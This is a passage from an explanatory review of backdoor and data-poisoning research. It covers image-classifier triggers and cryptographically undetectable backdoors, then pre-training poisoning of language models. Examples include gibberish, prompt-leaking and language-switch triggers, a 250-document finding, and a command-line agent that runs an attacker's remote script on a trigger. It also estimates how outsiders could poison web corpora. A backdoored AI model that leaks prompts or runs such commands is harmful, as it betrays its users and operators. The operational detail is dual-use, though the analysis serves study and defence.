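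The attack also works on photographs of bent images. WaNet displayed 50 bent images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack worked on 96 per cent. The attacker still had to edit the image file first, and nobody has bent a real road sign to match M.

### Four properties of an image trigger

Surveys often sort triggers into a single list of types. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, blended triggers, semantic triggers (meaningful features such as clothing) and transformations of the whole image. Some attacks fit two of these types. The glasses used by Chen and colleagues are both a patch and a semantic trigger, and a blended trigger also counts as a transformation. It is clearer to record four properties of each trigger separately.

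| Trigger | Do people see it? | Same in every image? | Digital or physical? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square (2017) | Yes | Yes | Mostly digital | Added patch |
| Sunglasses (2020) | Yes, but they look normal | Same object, different views | Physical | Added object |
| Hidden string (2020) | Hardly | No | Digital | Added noise |
| Sunset look (2020) | Yes, but it looks natural | Same style, different pixels | Digital | Style |
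| Extra waves (2021) | Hardly | Yes | Digital | Frequency |
| WaNet's bend (2021) | Sometimes | Same bend, different pixels | Digital | Geometry |

The sunglasses come from *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, for which Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven everyday objects. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, sunglasses gave an ASR of 94 to 100 per cent on three networks. Stickers, face tattoos and a bandana also exceeded 90 per cent on all three, and white tape did so on two. Earrings did worst, reaching 69 per cent on one network and lowering its clean accuracy from 100 to 92 per cent, because face recognisers rely most on the middle of the face. A visible trigger can still go unnoticed if, like sunglasses, it gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. Wenger and colleagues also found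 that objects edited into the training photographs could produce a backdoor that the real objects set off, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed some real photographs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained a network to hide a short string in each picture as faint noise that differs from picture to picture, to get around defences that look for one fixed pattern. With 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, the ASR was 99.5 per cent on 200 classes of photographs, and clean accuracy was 85.5 per cent, against 85.8 for a network without the backdoor. When they added the noise made for one picture to another, the ASR fell to 23.3 per cent on the photographs but stayed at 98.1 per cent on faces, where the trigger therefore worked much like a fixed one. They suggest that faces are so alike that the noise carries over.

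A program can also easily detect some triggers that people do not notice. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas and high frequencies for fine detail. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) slightly strengthen a medium and a high frequency in the colour information, to which the eye is less sensitive than to brightness. The average ASR was 98.78 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 per cent. This trigger looks like a faint texture spread over the picture. However, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) points out that natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so extra energy at higher frequencies stands out to anyone who computes them. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), this trigger is visible in the frequencies.

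In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) use an image's style as the trigger. An image generator makes each picture look as if it had been taken at sunset. As with WaNet, the network did not at first learn the trigger that the attacker designed. It learned only that triggered pictures were purplish, so a simple colour filter also set off the backdoor. To fix this, they found the neurons that reacted to the simple cue, generated pictures that contained it, added these to the training data with correct labels, and repeated the process. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, then failed to find the backdoor.

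Abbasi and colleagues see a persistent trade-off, in which triggers that are harder to see are often less likely to survive physical changes and heavy image processing. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes newer attacks that make triggered images resemble clean ones in the network's internal features as well as in their pixels.

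### Correct labels on the poisoned images

WaNet's poisoned images have wrong labels, but the victim never sees the training data and so cannot notice them. An attacker who only contributes data runs a greater risk that someone will inspect it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even when they put it on a quarter of a class's 5,000 images, the ASR exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes, because the network could already recognise the images by their content, such as a bird's shape, without using the trigger.

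They therefore made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the mark. One method was to turn them into adversarial examples for a separate network. A person still sees a bird, but the network being trained can learn the mark more easily than the bird. Poisoning 75 images this way, or 0.15 per cent of the dataset, gave an ASR above 50 per cent for half the classes. Turner and colleagues also tried a fainter mark, which needed about 300 images. As with the blended glasses, the attacker can switch to the full-strength mark after training. It worked almost every time in cases where the faint mark worked more than 20 per cent of the time.

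Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, leave the trigger out of the training data altogether. Let t be a picture from the target class, s̃ a picture from another class with a patch pasted on it, and f(·) the internal features that a pre-trained network computes from a picture. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of t

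The picture z looks like t to a person and has the right label, but to the network it resembles the patched picture. When the victim trains on z, the network therefore learns to put patched pictures in the target class.

Saha and colleagues added 100 such images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained a network to tell two classes apart. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.2 per cent, but on patched images from the other class it was only 43.7 per cent, compared with 98.7 for an honest network. The BadNets method did about equally well with the same number of images. The setting was favourable, though, because the victim retrained only the last layer and the features f stayed as the attacker expected. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4 per cent when the victim retrained one layer and 64.6 per cent with three. Souri, Fowl and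 colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, report that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch, and present one that works there. (Their attack is on image classifiers and is separate from the later work on language models called Sleeper Agents.)

"Clean-label" describes only the poisoned training samples. In the attack by Saha and colleagues, the trigger later shown to the trained model is a plain coloured square that anyone can see. WaNet instead uses wrong labels in training and a trigger that is hard to see. The better choice for an attacker depends on whether people are more likely to inspect the training data or the trained model's inputs.

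### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

WaNet evaded the detectors of its time, but a better detector might catch it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can, in some settings, plant an undetectable backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as the network grows) can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

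Their first theorem concerns a defender who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a component to an existing classifier, and this component changes the answer if the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. But a defender who can read the weights might see the component, since the construction does not hide it.

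The stronger theorem allows the defender to see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The method draws the weights gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. The attacker changes only the distribution of the gᵢ. The new gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers, but along one secret direction they cluster around evenly spaced values. Adding a small secret key to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. By the theorem, no polynomial-time test can detect this backdoor, whatever the training data, if certain lattice problems of the kind used in post-quantum cryptography are hard in the worst case.

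Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This goes further than their proof when the defender can see the weights. For that case, the theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights (a second version covers another type of neuron), whereas most networks have many layers and train all of them. They left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input with and without the key can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model useless.

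Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. Other researchers have addressed language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in their construction, even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

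None of these attackers relies on poisoned data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who does rely on it alone cannot get the same kind of protection if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. Collecting those examples may be hard, and the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It covers ordinary dirty-label poisoning, but not attacks like that of Saha and colleagues, which tailor the training images themselves to the trigger.

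## Language models pre-trained on poisoned text

The attackers in the image experiments could usually choose the labels or run the training, but someone who plants text on the web, hoping that a developer will collect it, can't do either. Pre-training text has no labels, the poisoned documents turn up at random points in a training run the attacker never sees, and the backdoor has to survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether a backdoor could persist under these conditions. They trained language models from scratch on poisoned text and then turned them into chatbots.

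Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for pre-training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or 100 million, and argue that an attacker could poison that share by editing Wikipedia alone.

The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. Every chatbot uses its own markers to separate the turns of a conversation, and an attacker would not know which ones the developer would choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the chats in the formats of five public models, none of which matched the format they used later. After pre-training, they applied SFT and then DPO, using clean conversations meant to make the model helpful and safe. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot behaved measurably differently from one trained the same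 way without poison.

### Four targets

| Target behaviour | Trigger? | Effect after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the prompt, including private parts | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

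To count gibberish automatically, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If a text has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and random characters have a very high one. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of each reply and counted any reply above 100 as gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots produced no more gibberish than the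 clean ones.

The prompt-repeating attack could reveal the confidential instructions that a company places before a user's message. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any reply revealed. They compared this with the share that clean models revealed when given a hand-written request designed to extract the prompt. The backdoor revealed less than the hand-written request on the smallest model and more on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models follow instructions better.

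The attack on the model's beliefs has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the chosen subject, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable. It therefore counts here as targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. The experiment used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with 40 questions about each pair in the training data and ten held back for the test. The test was fairly lenient, because the model only had to assign a higher probability to a prepared sentence that stated the falsehood than to one that contradicted it. The share of cases in which it did so rose by at most about 25 percentage points.

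Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation of why the attack on safety training failed. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. In the version published the following year, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before any safety training. The change matters a great deal to defenders, because the earlier explanation implied that ordinary safety training removes this kind of backdoor. If the later explanation is right, the experiment provides almost no evidence about safety training, since there was no working backdoor to remove.

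The later account fits the outputs better. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, so they had learned something about the trigger but could not produce a usable answer. The models were weak in general because they had been trained on only about 5 per cent of the full dataset. The largest averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, against 63 per cent for a fully trained model of the same design. A more capable model might well have learned the backdoor.

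Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack, in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.0001 per cent. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and it still clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001 per cent, or one poisoned token in every 100,000.

### A fixed number of documents

Every model in this experiment was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate was also a tenfold cut in the amount of poison. The results can't show whether the rate or the amount mattered. The difference is important to an attacker because developers train larger models on more text. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, each new generation of models is harder to poison.

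Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount commonly estimated to be most efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

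The target was again gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this target partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They could not have used compliance with harmful requests in the same way, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

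To measure the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated at that level. This is an average rise rather than a share of replies, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages in the earlier study.

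The share of poison in these runs was tiny. The 13-billion-weight model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016 per cent

At the 0.1 per cent rate of Zhang and colleagues, the same model would have needed about 155,000 such documents.

The table gives the same calculation for each size. The last column comes from charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers worked on the study.

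| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

All the models learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. With 500, the four sizes learned it at almost the same point in training and ended with rises between about 355 and 460. The clearest exception to the pattern is the smallest model with 250 documents, which learned the backdoor last and most weakly. If clean text diluted the poison, this model should have been the easiest to attack, because the share of poison in its training data was 22 times the share in the largest model's.

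The amounts also roughly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose lowest clearly effective poisoning rate amounted to a million poisoned tokens. Their next lower rate amounted to 100,000. Souly and colleagues later found that 420,000 tokens were enough but 168,000 were not. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs before it.

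### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

A rare trigger phrase is much like the sticker in the toy road-sign network. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain it, so adding more of them gives the model little reason to change what it does after the phrase. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these explanations because model size stayed the same. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution seems to be weak even when the model is no larger. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest model sizes.

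Souly and colleagues then tried a different target, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates (ASRs), whatever the poisoning rate.

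Training programs process text in batches and change the weights once per batch. The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight changes to learn the behaviour. If they are right, the number of poisoned documents matters only because it usually equals the number of poisoned batches. The two numbers would nearly always be equal in a real corpus, since a few hundred documents scattered among billions would rarely land in the same batch.

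The timing of the poisoning made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pre-training, from the middle and from near the end, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. However, four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every target and every way of delivering the poison.

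Fine-tuning gave a matching result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open chatbot with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for an ASR above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

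They fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so n has less influence. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned samples to reach an ASR of 80 per cent when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so it is safer to treat this one as a description of the range they tested than as a law.

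The fine-tuning test also favoured the attacker more than it appears to. Only the harmless questions in the clean data grew a hundredfold, while the examples of the model refusing a harmful request always equalled the poisoned samples in number. Those refusals seem the most likely to work against the backdoor, and the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer added thousands more. The number of poisoned samples needed also depended on the training settings. In one set of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when each weight change was made 16 times smaller.

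### Further training on clean data

After Pythia had learned the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues kept training it on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. Pythia's full pre-training takes 143,000 batches, so these runs cover only a small part of the training that would follow a backdoor planted early.

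The poisoned models sometimes switched to German after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon removed this fault but left much of the backdoor in place. This helps the attacker, because a tester is then less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Souly and colleagues used more directed training as a stand-in for safety training. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the ASR fell to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent. A developer can write such examples without knowing the trigger, but must guess the target behaviour, because the examples teach the model the exact opposite. This is realistic when the target is compliance with harmful requests, which safety training opposes anyway. It is less realistic for gibberish, which developers are unlikely to train against,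 and this may be why the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived SFT and DPO intact.

Souly and colleagues did not post-train the 72 models they trained from scratch, and they describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command can survive clean post-training. They found that its success rate rises with model size and stays above zero at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent.

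### How far the fixed number extends

The largest training set in the study had 260 billion tokens. The earlier estimate for a model with 520 billion weights, 11 trillion tokens, is about 42 times as large. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would make up roughly 0.000004 per cent. The results neither suggest nor rule out that the pattern stops holding between these two sizes. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

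The more serious limit is probably that the targets are simple. A model only has to stop making sense to produce gibberish, and it already knows the language it needs to switch to German. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 100 million tokens of poison meant to make them comply with harmful requests, more than 200 times the amount in 250 documents, but the attack failed. The number of documents needed may be nearly constant for any one target but differ enormously between targets.

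Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than one might expect, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a developer's dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer. This seems right, but the finding removes a reason for developers to feel safe, the belief that a large enough corpus makes a small amount of poisoned text harmless.

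### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

In all these experiments the poisoned documents contained the trigger, so a defender who suspected a particular phrase could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a response to a trigger that appears nowhere in the training text, as a way to protect datasets. A publisher could add such poison to a dataset before releasing it. If the publisher later suspected that a company had trained a model on the dataset without permission, it could give the model the secret prompt and look for the secret response.

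The method works through the changes that a text makes to a model's weights. Training on the secret prompt and response would push the weights in a certain direction. Bouaziz and colleagues looked for other texts that together push them in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos( ∇L(secret), Σ ∇L(poisonᵢ) )

where each ∇L is the slope of the error on a text, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues applies a similar idea to pictures. Text is harder to adjust than pixels, because a token can't change by a small amount. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities of different tokens at each position, and drew the final text from those probabilities.

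The secret prompt was a string of 256 random tokens, and the response was another one, five or ten random tokens. The models had 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion weights and were pre-trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which about 0.003 per cent were poison. Bouaziz and colleagues write that the poison shares no sequence of tokens with the secret. But the samples they print contain pieces of a five-token response, up to three tokens in a row, so the response is absent only as a complete sequence.

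They also set a lower bar for success than the other studies. The model doesn't have to write the response. Each of its tokens only has to be among the 20 that the model considers most likely at that point. For a model that never saw the poison, the chance of this is 20 in 49,136 per token, so the chance of a match on all five tokens is

(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

A publisher can therefore be almost certain after a single match. With five-token responses, 20 per cent of tokens passed for the smallest model, 80 per cent for the middle one and 100 per cent for the largest. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text did not change these figures, but that text was of the same kind as the pre-training data, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not turn the models into assistants.

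They also found that the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data. They increased the clean data from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens while keeping the poison at about 150,000 tokens. The share of response tokens that passed was 25, 25 and 20 per cent. This is a small test with one secret, but it supports the same conclusion as the work of Souly and colleagues, using a very different method.

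A defender could not find this backdoor by searching the corpus for its trigger, but the poison in its present form is easy to spot because it reads as a jumble of unrelated words. A publicly available program for rating text quality put every poisoned sample in the lowest class when Bouaziz and colleagues ran it on the dataset.

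## A command-line agent backdoored through web text

The poisoned language models described so far produced gibberish, German or a secret string. A command-line agent can do more damage because a computer runs the commands it writes. Hu and colleagues used poisoned pre-training text to make such an agent run a remote script when it meets a trigger. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, changing what the attack does without changing the planted behaviour.

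The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the pre-training corpus. Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. All later training used clean data. SFT used about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general tasks and safe replies. DPO used 9,369 pairs of replies chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues ran the whole process with three random seeds for each kind of poison.

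### Two kinds of poison and two triggers

The first kind of poison demonstrates the behaviour through invented chats, as the documents of Zhang and colleagues did. In each chat, the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues wrote these chats in 32 public formats and left out the format that the finished agent would use.

The other kind of document presents the behaviour as a fact, for example through a passing mention in a changelog, forum answer or software update note that the trigger calls for the command. Earlier work had found that a model trained on documents asserting something can come to act as if it were true. Hu and colleagues had a language model write the poison on 10,000 technical topics and in many styles, so that the documents had little in common except the rule.

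They tested each kind of poison with two triggers. One was a string of punctuation marks that does not occur in normal text. An attacker has to put this string where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, so the attack combines a backdoor with a form of prompt injection. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing a company's name, in this case Anthropic. Such paths could easily occur on that company's machines, so its own staff would supply the trigger, much as film reviewers did by mentioning Ed Wood. The path also determines which company is attacked. A defender can't simply delete it from the input, because the agent needs it to do its work.

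The tests used about 1,000 new requests for each trigger. The rare-string requests were routine jobs, such as finding files or checking disk space, followed by an extract from a ticket, chat or log that contained the string. The file-path requests were to set something up, with paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned data. A reply counted as a success if it contained the attacker's command. The test did not run the commands, but a second model checked a sample and judged that well over 90 per cent would have worked.

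The table shows the results at the end of all training for the poison that states a fact.

| Trigger | Weights | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
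| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Demonstrations worked far less well, reaching only 3.2 per cent in 32 tries with the file path and 0.0 per cent with the rare string, even on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but do not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. This is plausible, though the comparison was not perfectly even, since the factual documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20. The result makes filtering a corpus harder, because the more effective factual documents read like technical notes and are harder to recognise than invented chats.

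### One success in 32 tries

The headline figures of 92.7 and 10.5 per cent come from a lenient measure. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the command appeared in any of the replies. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 0.018, the single-try rate for the rare string, this comes to 44 per cent. The measured figure was only 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few requests. Almost nine in ten requests never produced the command. On the rest, the attack worked on about 17 per cent of tries (1.8/10.5).

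Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This argument is more reasonable for an attacker who can wait for a whole company's staff to use the agent than for one who has a single chance on a single machine. The measure hardly affects the conclusion for the file path, since running a stranger's script on half of all tries would be disastrous anyway. But it makes the rare-string attack, which works about once in 56 tries, look considerably stronger.

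The results also varied widely between seeds. With the file path, the middle-sized model's score over 32 tries ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. With the rare string, the largest model's score ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and SFT made it more visible. The largest model's average score with the file path was 30.2 per cent after pre-training, 92.0 after SFT, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pre-trained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test. A developer who tested for this backdoor before SFT could therefore miss it, and in one of the three runs the score at that point was only 1.3 per cent.

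### What the controls rule out

Models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models never produced it after post-training on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test requests, or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of replies.

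Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on five benchmarks, against 58.3 for the clean model. The finished agents were weak, however. The largest poisoned ones wrote exactly the expected command for only 11.5 per cent of ordinary requests, and the clean one for 11.9 per cent. Each test also involved only a single reply, whereas a working agent performs a long series of actions.

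Hu and colleagues do not report a control in which the setup request contains a different path. Running a remote script is a common way to set up software, and one of the requests they print asks for one. The agent might therefore run the attacker's script for setup requests that mention another company, or none. Such a backdoor would be less precise, and the agent's owner would be more likely to discover it by accident.

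The same problem affects the comparison between the triggers. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded any task that involved downloading or installing something, so the attacker's command was a natural answer to many of the file-path requests but a bizarre one to the rare-string requests. Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent probably comes from the requests rather than the triggers.

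### Smaller amounts of poison

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the largest model, using the rare string and factual documents. They did only one run at each of these rates.

| Poisoning rate | Documents | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
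| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The starting figure of 20.0 per cent comes from the most successful of the three main runs. At the lowest rate, the attack worked at least once on about 14 of the 1,000 requests. The agent never produced the command for the same requests without the trigger, so a very weak backdoor does seem to have survived. But the score was lower at the higher of the two reduced rates, which suggests that both scores are mostly noise around a small number.

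The attack failed completely with 250 documents, in five runs that covered all three model sizes. Souly and colleagues had made models produce gibberish with the same number, but their documents were about eight times as long and they tested before post-training. The 2,500 short documents are a fairer comparison because they contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used, and they also had almost no effect. Training an agent to write one particular command therefore seems to take far more poison than training a model to produce gibberish.

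### Whether outsiders can reach the corpus

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do the same. They began with image collections published as lists of web addresses and captions. An attacker can replace images in these collections by buying expired domains. In each of the ten collections they examined, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images for no more than 60 dollars a year.

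They bought some of these domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether so little control would be enough, they altered their own copy of a collection of 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 images for each target made a model give a chosen picture the wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. This was targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, but it shows that an attacker can do harm by changing only the images and not the captions.

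Carlini and colleagues also searched two collections for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, and found none. They proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of each image so that users can discard any that have changed. Six of the collections adopted this defense, but it also discards many images that changed for harmless reasons. In one collection, 2.9 million images were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly.

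Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that edit limits and account blocks would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Wikipedia could reduce the risk by copying articles in random order, or by delaying the release of each copy until it includes moderators' corrections.

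Zhang and colleagues relied on this estimate when they argued that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of a corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the training data they considered, and 6.5 per cent of that is a little under 0.3 per cent of the total. The argument is weaker for newer corpora. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is also the source of FineWeb. Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia because its pages have no trusted original to be checked against and no moderator to correct them.

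### Poison in web comments

Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could reach this larger part of the corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. They split the question into three steps and estimated a probability for each:

- The page has comments. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl.
- The comment is still there after a program has reduced the page to plain text. This was so in 71.9 per cent of cases.
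- The page passes the filters that developers use to remove junk. General rules passed 28.8 per cent of pages, language checks passed 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a quality score passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, which makes about 5.5 per cent overall.

The chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison in the corpus is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013 = 0.13 per cent

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. By the same figures, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, because most of those pages have nowhere to post one.

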